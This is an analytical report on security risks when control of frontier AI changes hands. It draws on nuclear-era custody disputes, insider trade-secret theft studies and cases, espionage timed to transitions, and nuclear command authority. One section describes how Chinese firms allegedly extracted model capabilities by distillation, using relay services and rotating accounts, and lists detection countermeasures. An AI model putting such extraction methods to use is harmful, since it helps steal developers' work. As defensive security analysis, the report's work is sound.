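The Army had built the bombs and expected to use them. Under Executive Order 9816 the AEC owned every atomic weapon, but the armed forces would still have to deliver them in a war. The AEC also needed soldiers to prepare the bombs, because in 1946 Groves had put a special Army battalion in charge of assembling weapons at Sandia Base in New Mexico. The AEC's custody of the weapons therefore depended partly on people who answered to the Army.

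The transfer caused a dispute over military control of atomic weapons and fissionable material. In July 1947 a board reviewing the previous year's bomb tests at Bikini Atoll urged the military chiefs to reconsider whether the armed forces should control all fissionable material after production, and whether they should have a representative on the AEC. In July 1948 Truman decided to leave the weapons with the AEC.

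The military kept pressing for control of the weapons. Hewlett and Duncan describe a March 1949 session of the Joint Committee at which Nichols argued that the armed services should design, produce and hold them. He said the services, as the users, could do more to improve the weapons. He thought the AEC resisted mainly because it felt the weapons were not yet fit to hand over. Nichols, who had helped run the programme for the AEC two years earlier, was now a major general in charge of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, which prepared the services to handle atomic bombs.

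In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman released nine bomb cores to the Air Force, and military custody expanded afterwards. The dispute over custody never led to a seizure because both sides accepted that the President could settle it.

### The investigation of 1949

On 7 February 1949 employees at the Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, found that a bottle containing about 289 grams of uranium was missing from a storage vault. They told the AEC's local security officer a week later. The Chicago office thought that somebody had misplaced the bottle or emptied it into a can with other uranium, and it assigned one technician to find out. Checking was slow because only careful laboratory analysis could show whether the missing uranium had been mixed with uranium of a different enrichment. The office told Washington on 21 March and asked the FBI to investigate on 28 March. The AEC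 informed the Joint Committee's chairman on 27 April, 79 days after the discovery.

The *New York Daily News* published the story on 18 May. By then the laboratory had recovered all but about four grams (1.4%) of the uranium, but had not recovered the bottle. AEC officials assured the Joint Committee that nobody had stolen anything. Senator William Knowland did not understand how the officials could be certain where any of their material was.

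The transfer did not obviously contribute to this. The AEC had run Argonne for two years, and fissionable material was one of the few things it had received an inventory of. The slow response was the AEC's own failure, and Lilienthal admitted that it had taken far too long to call the FBI.

Hickenlooper, who had lost the chairmanship when the Democrats won the 1948 elections, demanded Lilienthal's resignation on 22 May 1949 and accused him of "incredible mismanagement". During hearings that ran until 25 August, he also complained about staff turnover, cost overruns at Hanford and the AEC's use of emergency clearances. *Mystery Of Missing Uranium In U.S.A* (Chronicle (Levin), June 1949), a New Zealand newspaper report, relayed his claim that these clearances broke the law by giving people access to secret information.

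The emergency clearances may be partly a result of the transfer, because the Act of 1946 had introduced FBI investigations on a larger scale than the programme had ever known. Two lawyers who reviewed the system in 1947 expected the AEC to process 74,000 clearances that year, but by the end of December the FBI had completed just over 40,000 full investigations. The two figures may not be directly comparable, but a backlog of that size would help to explain why the AEC let some people start work before their investigations were finished, much as Groves had done during the war.

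The Joint Committee cleared the AEC, but Time reports that ten Democrats backed the finding and six Republicans voted against it. A party-line vote is poor evidence of how well the programme had been managed. The investigation also made some staff wary of handling sensitive material. One scientist at Oak Ridge asked to give up all plutonium recovery work, fearing for their reputation if some went missing. Staff who expect a scandal over a few missing grams have a reason to search quietly before telling anyone, which is roughly what had already happened at Argonne.

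### Klaus Fuchs

None of these incidents was as serious as Klaus Fuchs's espionage. Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 to June 1946 as a member of the British mission. In 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the implosion bomb. He then returned to Britain, joined its atomic research establishment at Harwell and kept passing on secrets until 1949. American codebreakers found evidence of his spying in old Soviet messages, and he confessed in January 1950.

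Fuchs's most valuable thefts took place while the Army had undivided control, and he left Los Alamos before the Atomic Energy Act became law, so the transfer cannot have caused them. It was also unlikely to reveal him. The FBI's list, as Groves described it, covered people still employed on the project, and Fuchs had been gone for five months. A document inventory would not have exposed him either, because he could pass on what he knew without removing any papers.

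After 1946 Fuchs spied in Britain, outside the AEC's custody, though he still knew what he had learned at Los Alamos. The AEC took over a programme from which secrets had already been stolen, much as Marriott bought Starwood with an intruder already in its network. Marriott, however, could have found and removed the intruder by searching that network.

Fuchs's case also weakens the idea that settled routine protects secrets. Los Alamos in 1945 had an established security system and no transfer of control under way, yet Fuchs still passed the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union. He gained access because the Army relied on Britain, its wartime ally, to vet the scientists it sent. Groves was uneasy about this. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Stan Norris notes that Groves had clashed with a British official over background checks on some members of the mission. The change of control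 may even have limited the damage, since the Act of 1946 restricted what the United States could share with other countries, including Britain.

The AEC suffered much of the political damage anyway. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four days after Hickenlooper's hearings ended and earlier than most American experts had predicted. Fuchs confessed within the next five months. Wellerstein counts both events among the shocks that defeated the AEC's attempts to reform the secrecy rules it had inherited from the Army.

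## Staff departures, leaks and insider theft

Everyone who leaves an AI lab takes knowledge with them, as Klaus Fuchs did when he left Los Alamos, and some people also take files. A handover can cause many people to leave within a few months, and it can give even loyal staff a reason to keep copies of files.

### Why people take material

Much of the published evidence on motives comes from CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University that collects American court cases of insider crime. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) examines 48 cases. In 27 of them, someone acting mostly alone took material to a new job or a side business. In the other 21, a leader recruited insiders for a larger plan, such as setting up a competitor.

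Many of the thieves seem to have believed that the work was theirs. In 79% of cases they took material from their own area of responsibility, and 48% had helped to develop it. Formal agreements had limited effect, since 44% had signed one saying that the employer owned the work. Signs of dissatisfaction appeared in only 23% of cases, usually after the employer had refused a pay rise, promotion or relocation, and sometimes after a threat of layoffs. A new job was a common motive, but 37% of those acting alone had no specific plan and took the material in case they needed it later.

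A handover can give staff several of these motives at once. They may expect layoffs, rivals know they are unsettled, and researchers whose employer is about to disappear may feel more strongly that their work belongs to them. Some may also fear what the new owner will do with the model, or that it will shut the project down. The CERT studies have no category for these fears, so their frequency as a motive is unknown.

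One of the CERT cases looks much like a hostile version of a hiring deal. A department head at a securities firm had his employees collect documents to take to a competitor. Over one weekend he sent in resignation letters for himself and every recruit, and they all started work at the competitor the following week.

### How theft clusters around departure

In the 2011 study, 56% of the thieves stole something within a month of resigning, and 29% had started more than a month before they left. Early starts were more common in the cases with a leader (43%) than among people acting alone (19%). Moore and colleagues warn against generalising confidently from these cases, which include only people who were caught and prosecuted.

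CERT later tried to work out how far back an employer should look when somebody resigns. In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) started with 93 thefts but could use only the 26 in which the thief stole before leaving, the employer discovered it afterwards, and the dates were accurate to within a day. For each, they counted the days between the last known theft and the departure.

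They then fitted a geometric distribution to these gaps. In this model, counting back from the day of departure, each day has about a 2.05% chance of being the day of the last theft if there was no theft on a later day. The share of last thefts within the final n days is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.0205)ⁿ, which is about 46% for 30 days and 71% for 60 days. The 60-day figure is close to the 70% the researchers got from simulations.

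The 70% comes from a model, and a statistical test rejected the model's fit to the data (p = 0.017). The researchers used the model anyway because they had so few cases, and argued that it errs towards a longer review period. The earlier study partly supports them, since its figure for the last month was 56%, higher than the model's 46%. But the sample includes only thieves who left, so it can't show what share of leavers steal, or whether that share rises when a company changes hands.

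The CERT figures also count back from the day a person leaves, which may be months before or after the handover. The employer often learns that date only when the person resigns, so most of the review has to rely on old logs. A new owner without the previous owner's logs couldn't do the review.

### Departures to a rival

Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. According to Waymo, he downloaded about 14,000 files in December 2015, a few weeks before he resigned. He then founded Otto, a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought in 2016. Waymo began to suspect theft after a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee into an email containing a circuit board design. It sued Uber in February 2017 and settled a year later for Uber shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft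 in 2020 and received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it.

The timing fits the CERT pattern. Google wasn't changing hands when Levandowski left, so the case is more useful as a warning to buyers. Before the Otto deal closed, Uber hired investigators to examine the founders, and they found that Levandowski still had Google material. Unlike Marriott, whose review missed the intruder in Starwood's network, Uber went ahead after its review had found the problem. It had even agreed to cover some of the legal costs if Google sued. A company that takes over an AI lab could similarly acquire a third party's secrets along with the staff.

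AI labs have since brought similar complaints. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok model, alleging that he copied confidential files shortly before resigning to join OpenAI. According to xAI, he had also sold about $7 million of its stock. These are one side's allegations, but they resemble the CERT cases, in which employees had already arranged a new job and copied files in their last days at the old one.

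### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole more than two thousand pages of confidential material by uploading them to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. The pages described the chips, networking equipment and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models. By June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own, later known as Zhisuan. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

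Google might well have missed the theft if it had reviewed only Ding's last 60 days, because the files had left its internal network months earlier. CERT defines a theft as a transfer off the employer's systems or premises. By that definition, his last theft was probably the final upload, about eight months before he left. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports the prosecutors' claim that while Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his identification card to make it seem that he was at the office.

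A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he uploaded the files, that China's government would benefit. Prosecutors had cited Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, but he applied in late 2023, after the uploads had ended.

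On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the remaining counts. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

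In October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three MiraclePlus affiliates. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan early funding. MiraclePlus denies this in The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

At sentencing, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", but his August ruling had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If the earlier description is fair, the case is more worrying for a lab in the middle of a handover, because a feeble effort succeeded for about a year at one of the world's largest technology companies, with no change of control to distract its security staff.

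The defence also disputed whether the documents were trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer argued that breaking an employer's rules is not a crime. The jury rejected this argument, but it might be more persuasive in a case involving a handover, when two companies' rules overlap and nobody has settled which documents belong to whom.

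### Vasili Mitrokhin and the moving archive

Between 1972 and 1984, Vasili Mitrokhin oversaw the transfer of the foreign intelligence archive of the KGB, the Soviet security service, from central Moscow to new headquarters on the edge of the city. The job required him to check the files, so nobody found it odd that he read them. He took notes by hand, carried them out in his clothes, and hid them at his country house. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, he took samples to British diplomats in Latvia, and British intelligence brought him, his family and the notes to Britain later that year.

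The archive was moving between two buildings of the same organisation, with no change of control, but the move still gave one man a legitimate reason to see almost everything. During a handover of frontier AI, the engineers who transfer the weights and documents will be in a similar position. They may be harder to monitor than anyone else in the lab because copying files is their job.

Mitrokhin's motive is also missing from the CERT list. By his own account, he had become disillusioned with the Soviet system and wanted to preserve a record of what the KGB had done. He had no new job lined up, and he kept the notes for years after he retired. Checks for money problems or job offers would probably not have identified him.

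### Why know-how is harder to hold than weights

Ding's files described how Google builds and runs its AI supercomputers. This kind of knowledge, along with the training methods behind a model, exists in many places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its study of weights, gives the example of a training recipe that exists as code, as internal documents and in its developers' memories. A thief can copy the code, steal the documents or get a developer talking, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to explain in a casual conversation.

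Stolen weights are useful immediately but become outdated. Stolen know-how, such as a training method, can improve every later model, but only for someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A rival lab has all of these, so a researcher who moves there may be a bigger risk to know-how than a criminal who breaks in.

The RAND team defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which correspond to the same five attacker capacities as the levels for weights. A lab first needs suitable protection for its weights, then adds the measures for protecting insights.

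| Insight security level | Matching attackers | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Amateurs; professional opportunists | Basic security and common industry practice, with some division of information from ISL2 |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal classification of data, an insider-threat programme, divided networks, checks on suppliers |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Standard and top-priority state operations | Isolated sites shielded against stray signals, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |

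The largest gap concerns people. Experts consulted for the study rated human intelligence threats, and weaknesses in a lab's staffing and procedures, as highly feasible routes for attackers of every capability level, even amateurs. The ratings come from only 20 experts and don't measure how often such attacks happen. Technical controls can't stop an employee from saying too much at a conference. A formal insider-threat programme appears only at ISL3, so a lab that meets only ISL1 and ISL2 may have no organised way to deal with a disgruntled leaver.

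Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the information they need, as the main defence. The CERT cases offer some support. In 52% of the thefts with a leader, the main insider had access to only part of the target material and had to get the rest, often by recruiting colleagues, which gave the employer more chances to notice the theft. A handover makes compartmentalisation harder, however, because the new owner's engineers need someone to explain how the parts fit together. The meetings and documents that explain this are then among the most valuable things in the lab.

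### When disclosure is not theft

Some staff will want to take material out because they think the handover is wrong. Executives might be selling a model in breach of export law, for example, or giving the new owner a false account of its dangers. An employee who shows a regulator the relevant emails is trying to expose wrongdoing, and does not need to take the weights or the training code. A thief can also claim to be acting in the public interest, so a person's stated motive is a weaker guide than what they took, who received it and whether they could have proved the point with less.

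In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 draws a similar line. It protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but not people who give the secret to a newspaper. It may not help an employee who thinks a handover is lawful but dangerous. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, goes further by protecting certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks and requiring large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

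Either reporting channel could fail during a handover. An internal channel may close with the old company or pass to the managers whom the report is about. If the government is taking over the lab, a report to a government official may reach the people responsible for the takeover. It would be safer to add a channel to an outside recipient whom neither party controls, such as an inspector general or a court-appointed monitor, and to open it before the handover begins. The recipient would need secure premises and staff who can judge technical evidence, or the channel could itself become a source of leaks.

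Protected reporting channels improve security as well as letting staff act on their conscience. Staff are often the first to notice an unrecorded copy or an account that nobody closed, and they are more likely to report it if they don't expect punishment. Without a safe way to report, they may stay silent or leak what they have to outsiders. Mitrokhin could not safely report the KGB's crimes to anyone inside the Soviet Union, so he could only stay silent or copy files in secret, though a safe channel might not have satisfied him.

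### Retention pay, access and exit checks

Retention pay keeps people who know how the system works, and might have prevented a theft like Leonid Smirnov's at Luch, which he blamed on his collapsing salary. It does less to stop people who steal out of ambition or a sense of ownership. Google had paid Levandowski about $120 million in bonuses, and he still took its files when he left. If everyone is paid on a single date, many may leave the day after. Spreading the payments until well after the move would avoid a rush.

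A lab can also pay departing staff not to work for rivals for a time, where the law allows it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A long paid notice period would therefore make a leaver's knowledge less valuable, although some ideas remain useful for years.

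Removing access early works best for weights, since few people need to copy them. It is harder for code and documents, because departing staff may need them to teach their successors. It also does nothing about material that someone has already taken, as Ding had by April 2023. Announcing the cuts weeks ahead might prompt people to copy what they are about to lose. A lab could reduce each person's access as their part of the transfer ends, rather than set one deadline for everyone.

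Moore and colleagues propose an exit check in which the personnel department tells the IT staff who is leaving, the IT staff examine that person's recent activity, and the people responsible for the data decide whether anything looks wrong. The lab can then raise any concerns at the exit interview, while it still has some influence over the person. When they wrote in 2013, they knew of no organisation that had tried the method. They also did not explain how a reviewer should tell theft from ordinary work, which is difficult during a migration, when everyone is moving files.

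False accusations could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 400 people leave during a handover and four have taken something. Based on the 70% estimate, a 60-day review might catch three at best. If 5% of the other 396 also look suspicious, the lab will investigate about 20 innocent people to find three thieves. Treating all 23 as suspects would create the kind of grievance that motivates some thefts, and colleagues who saw it might leave too.

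Monitoring private messages may also discourage staff from contacting a regulator or a lawyer. A lab gets most of the benefit with less harm by recording who opens and copies sensitive files, and by having someone outside the employee's management chain review any alerts. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists vetting for access to sensitive AI among the measures the field should develop. Background checks are a weaker substitute for monitoring, though, because a check made at hiring can't detect a motive that appears only when the company is sold.

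## Espionage timed to a handover

A planned handover usually has a date, and a foreign intelligence service that learns the date can plan around it. The service might rush to collect what it can before the deadline or approach staff who are about to lose their jobs. Both kinds of attempt should increase once people know about the transfer. The service might also have had access for years and use it when the defences are weakest. In that case, it gained access before the handover was announced, and only the theft falls within the exposure window.

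### Nordhausen, 1945

American troops captured Nordhausen, in central Germany, on 11 April 1945. In tunnels nearby, concentration camp prisoners had built V-2s, the first long-range ballistic missiles. The Allies had already assigned the area to the Soviet occupation zone, so the Americans knew they would have to leave.

Major James Hamill had orders to send parts for 100 V-2s to the United States. His trains left for the port of Antwerp between 22 and 31 May, with 341 wagons in all. He assumed Soviet troops might arrive on 1 June, though they did not come until early July. German engineers had hidden about 14 tons of V-2 papers in a mine at Dörnten, which was due to pass to the British. Major Robert Staver learned the location from a German manager and removed the papers in late May, just before the British took over. In June the Americans also moved about a thousand rocket workers and relatives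 west.

The removals are well documented, but the orders behind them are less certain. Hamill later said that his formal orders were to leave the plant's plans and equipment for the Soviet Union, but that superiors told him off the record to take as much as he could without making it obvious.

Nordhausen is a clear case of collecting before a known deadline, but the Americans already held the site. The AI equivalent would be a company or government copying its own model just before giving it up. It could still hand over everything it had promised, and nothing would be missing to alert the new holder. Hamill also worked to the earliest date the Soviets might arrive, which suggests that postponing an announced transfer may not slow someone who is already collecting.

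The rush gave the United States a head start but did not keep the rocket from the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers gathered the remaining parts, hired Germans who had stayed, and launched a V-2 of their own in October 1947.

### Recruiting people whose jobs are ending

The Stasi, East Germany's security service, began to collapse after the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989. The new authorities let its foreign intelligence branch close itself down, and by mid-1990 the branch had destroyed most of its files. But the CIA obtained microfilm copies of its card indexes. One index held real names and another held code names, and registration numbers linked the two, so someone with both could identify agents.

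The CIA let German investigators read the films in 1993, and between 2000 and 2003 it gave Germany copies of the German material on 381 CD-ROMs. The films, known by the German code name Rosenholz, helped identify Rainer Rupp, who had spied for East Germany at NATO headquarters. Accounts differ on when and how the CIA got them. Some date the acquisition to the winter of 1989–90 and others to as late as 1992. In one version a KGB officer sold films that the Stasi had entrusted to the KGB, and in another a Stasi officer supplied them. If either is right, the source probably worked for an organisation that was closing or retreating, but the CIA has never published its own account.

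There is better evidence that the CIA was approaching people at the time. Markus Wolf, who had run the foreign branch until 1986, wrote in his memoirs that a CIA representative visited him in May 1990 and offered him money and a home in California in return for his help. German unification was months away and Wolf expected to be prosecuted, but he refused.

Destroying the paper files did not protect East Germany's agents, because a copy already existed elsewhere. It mainly hurt Germany, which had to ask a foreign intelligence service for the index to those agents. Similarly, an AI lab's new owner can't be sure it holds the only copy of a model just because the old owner has deleted its own.

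American officials worried about similar approaches when the Trump administration dismissed large numbers of federal workers in 2025. In February the press reported on a document in which the Naval Criminal Investigative Service said it had high confidence that foreign adversaries were trying to recruit federal employees and exploit the planned layoffs. In April the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the FBI and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency warned that foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, were posing online as consultancies, headhunters and think tanks to reach current and former officials.

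Max Lesser, an American researcher, found a network of apparently fake consulting firms whose job advertisements targeted laid-off government workers. Reuters, which reported his findings, could not establish whether the Chinese government was behind the network or whether anyone had taken a job. The official warnings did not identify any dismissed worker who had handed over secrets either.

The method predates the layoffs. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an agent of Chinese intelligence, had advertised jobs at a fake consultancy and received more than 400 CVs. According to his plea documents, about 90% came from American military and government personnel with security clearances. He looked for people who were unhappy at work or short of money. Mass layoffs make such people easier to find because many announce online that they need a job, and a takeover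 that dismissed a lab's engineers would have the same effect.

### Access that predates the handover

Spies who already have access may not need a handover. Klaus Fuchs, for example, gave away the design of the atomic bomb before there was a handover to exploit.

Espionage discovered during a transition may have started long before it. In December 2020, between the American presidential election and the inauguration, the security firm FireEye discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden a back door in an update to network software made by SolarWinds. The attackers had used it to enter at least nine federal agencies. SolarWinds had started sending out the tampered update in March, when nobody knew who would win the election, so the date of discovery does not by itself show that Russia timed the operation to the change of administration.

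Clear cases of an intelligence service waiting until a change of control weakened the defences are harder to find. The Starwood attacker had access before Marriott bought the company, but didn't wait for the deal to close before copying databases. Criminals came closer to this pattern when they took more than $400 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX around the time it filed for bankruptcy in 2022. A patient state operation would be harder to recognise, because investigators would have to know both when the spy gained access and why they had waited.

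### Insiders and false hires at AI firms

AI companies are already targets, even without a handover. Google's Threat Intelligence Group warned in September 2026 that hackers are "increasingly targeting AI assets", including model weights, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. When Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts to rank priorities for AI security, the experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first for importance. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security, but that recommendation is addressed to governments.

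An attacker can recruit an existing employee or apply for a job. North Korean workers have applied for remote jobs on a large scale, using stolen or invented identities. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, and the worker controls it from abroad, so the connection appears to be American. In June 2025 the US Justice Department said that participants in one such scheme had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies. In that case, someone overseas gained access to export-controlled technical data at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

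North Korea's main aim in placing remote workers at companies is usually to earn wages, though some of the workers have stolen code or extorted their employers. There is no public evidence that they choose companies that are changing hands. A handover could still help them, because the new owner inherits remote staff it has never met, and it needs temporary engineers quickly. Meeting every remote worker in person before renewing their access would be slow, but it would catch people whom a check of the old personnel files might miss.

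### Distillation and the advisory of September 2026

The largest known effort to extract capabilities from American AI models relies on distillation, which needs neither insiders nor a handover. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, discards the poor answers, and trains another model on the rest.

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said this was "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it. A billion tokens takes up about four or five gigabytes, compared with terabytes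 for a frontier model's weights. The tokens also leave through the service that the company sells to customers.

The agencies say the firms reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of "transfer stations", which relay requests and hide their origin. The firms also shared subscriptions bought in bulk and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese labs of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN. An average of about 670 exchanges per account may look ordinary unless somebody compares the accounts.

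To detect such campaigns, the agencies recommend looking for round-the-clock use and new accounts that immediately reach their limits. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), their suggested countermeasures include quietly sending suspects to a weaker model or varying its answers to make them less useful for training. These measures need staff to watch customer accounts, and a handover might distract those staff. But the campaigns had been running for nearly two years, and the agencies don't connect them to any change of control.

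Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to treat the details with caution, since the agencies did not publish the underlying records.

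China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique, and said some American companies had disclosed that they too had distilled Chinese models. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* reports that the ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary commerce and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Both governments had an incentive to state their case strongly because Presidents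 Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI later that month.

Much of the dispute is about where legitimate use ends. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into mainstream industry. Distillation isn't illegal in itself. Reuters reports that at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report, American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

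The companies' replies are patchy. The agencies claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation (training on another model's answers) and credits them to changes in the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Both sides could be partly right, because a better architecture doesn't rule out distillation.

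Distillation gives a developer less than stealing the weights would. It can transfer selected skills to a smaller model but cannot reproduce everything the original can do, and the developer still needs a model to train. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told VOA that defences against distillation mainly affect the later stages of training, while limits on computing power affect the large initial runs behind flagship models. Someone who stole the weights would already have the product of such a run. Evidence of distillation during a handover therefore does not indicate that a lab's weights have leaked, and stopping distillation does not make the weights safer.

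If a government announced that it would take over a model and withdraw it from public sale, distillers would have to collect the model's answers before the withdrawal. This is an inference, since no government has done this with a frontier model.

### Does a transfer date create a deadline?

A scheduled handover can give a spy who already has access a reason to steal a model sooner. Suppose the spy can make only one attempt to copy a model, because the attempt would probably expose them. The current model is worth 100 units to the spy's employer, and the one due in six months will be worth 150. If the spy has a 95% chance of keeping access until then, waiting is worth 142.5 units on average, which is better than copying the current model. If a handover would cut that chance to 50%, waiting is worth only 75 units, so copying the current model before the handover is better. With these values,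 stealing early is better whenever the chance of keeping access is below two thirds.

This example uses invented numbers, but it illustrates how a transfer meant to remove intruders could provoke a theft beforehand. Waiting becomes more attractive, however, if the spy expects the new holder to be careless or expects to get a job on the migration team. A lab therefore can't assume the danger begins on the day of the transfer. In the hospital mergers that Clement studied, hacking began to rise before the deals closed, although those attackers were probably looking for ransoms.

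As of early December 2026, no publicly known case shows an attack on an AI company timed to a change of control, though public evidence might not reveal such timing. To tell a rushed operation from a long-standing one, investigators would need to know when the attacker first gained access and when news of the transfer first spread, including among insiders before the public announcement. Before it opens negotiations, a lab that expects to change hands could start keeping records that would help establish both dates.

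## Unclear authority over nuclear weapons during leadership changes

In a disputed change of leadership, two people may each claim the right to give orders, and the staff who hold the asset have to choose between them. Governments have faced this problem with nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) finds that four of the nine states that had built such weapons (France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan) went through political crises that affected control of the weapons. As far as historians know, nobody stole or used a weapon in any of these crises.

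### The parts of nuclear command

A nuclear command system has to specify who may order a launch, who confirms that the order is genuine, who physically holds the weapons, and what blocks unauthorised use. The weapons must always fire when the proper authority orders it and never fire otherwise, and these two requirements are in tension.

In the United States, only the President may order a nuclear strike. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase, known as the football, that holds the strike options and a means of communication. The President calls a military command centre and proves his identity with a code from a card he is supposed to carry. Officers there send an encrypted order to the missile, submarine and bomber crews, who check it against their own codes. Coded locks and a two-person rule stop the crews from acting alone. The President's code confirms his identity, but not his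 sanity or the lawfulness of the order, and no law requires the defence secretary to agree.

Rules on who may give orders often assume that the threat comes from abroad. A state that fears a surprise attack lets authority pass quickly to someone else if the leader dies or stops answering, so conspirators may be able to gain that authority by cutting the leader's telephone lines.

Confirmation can fail because of carelessness. Sokolski and Tertrais report that in May 1981 François Mitterrand, the newly elected French president, left the launch codes from his predecessor at home in the suit he had worn the day before. Around 2000, Bill Clinton mislaid his code card, and nobody noticed for months. Someone can also take the equipment. When Boris Yeltsin had a heart attack in November 1995, his head of security took the Russian president's launch console and reportedly said, "Whoever has the button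 has the power."

Physical custody of nuclear weapons depends on crews and guards, whose loyalties may divide when the leadership splits. Coded locks restrain these crews and guards only if the locks are installed on the weapons and someone else holds the codes. Until the early 1990s, American submarine commanders could technically launch their missiles without any input from outside the submarine.

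### The French test device in Algeria

In April 1961 a French general in the Sahara received contradictory orders about an atomic device. President de Gaulle was moving towards independence for Algeria, and on the night of 21 April four generals led by Maurice Challe seized Algiers to stop him. At Reggan, far to the south, scientists were preparing France's fourth nuclear test, planned for 1 May.

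Tertrais reconstructs what followed in his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais. De Gaulle had the test brought forward. Challe telephoned General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test group, and asked him to keep the "little bomb" because it would be useful. Thiry's group answered to Paris, but the base answered to the Sahara command on local defence. The general in charge of that command had sided with the revolt and told all units in the region, including the base, to obey Challe.

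Thiry hesitated for about a day. He and the atomic energy commission's scientists had custody of the device. The scientists urged him to go ahead, partly because they feared the rebels would use it to bargain with Paris. Some of the soldiers at the base openly sympathised with the revolt. The scientists sent a guarded but empty convoy to the test tower, while an engineer drove the nuclear components there in a small Citroën. The device exploded at 6:05 on 25 April, about four hours after the generals in Algiers had given up, although nobody at Reggan knew that yet.

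The rebels never got the device because Thiry eventually obeyed and the revolt collapsed quickly. Even if they had captured it, they could hardly have used it as a weapon, because it relied on automatic assembly machinery in the tower. The haste probably spoiled the test, which yielded roughly one kiloton instead of the planned 6 to 18.

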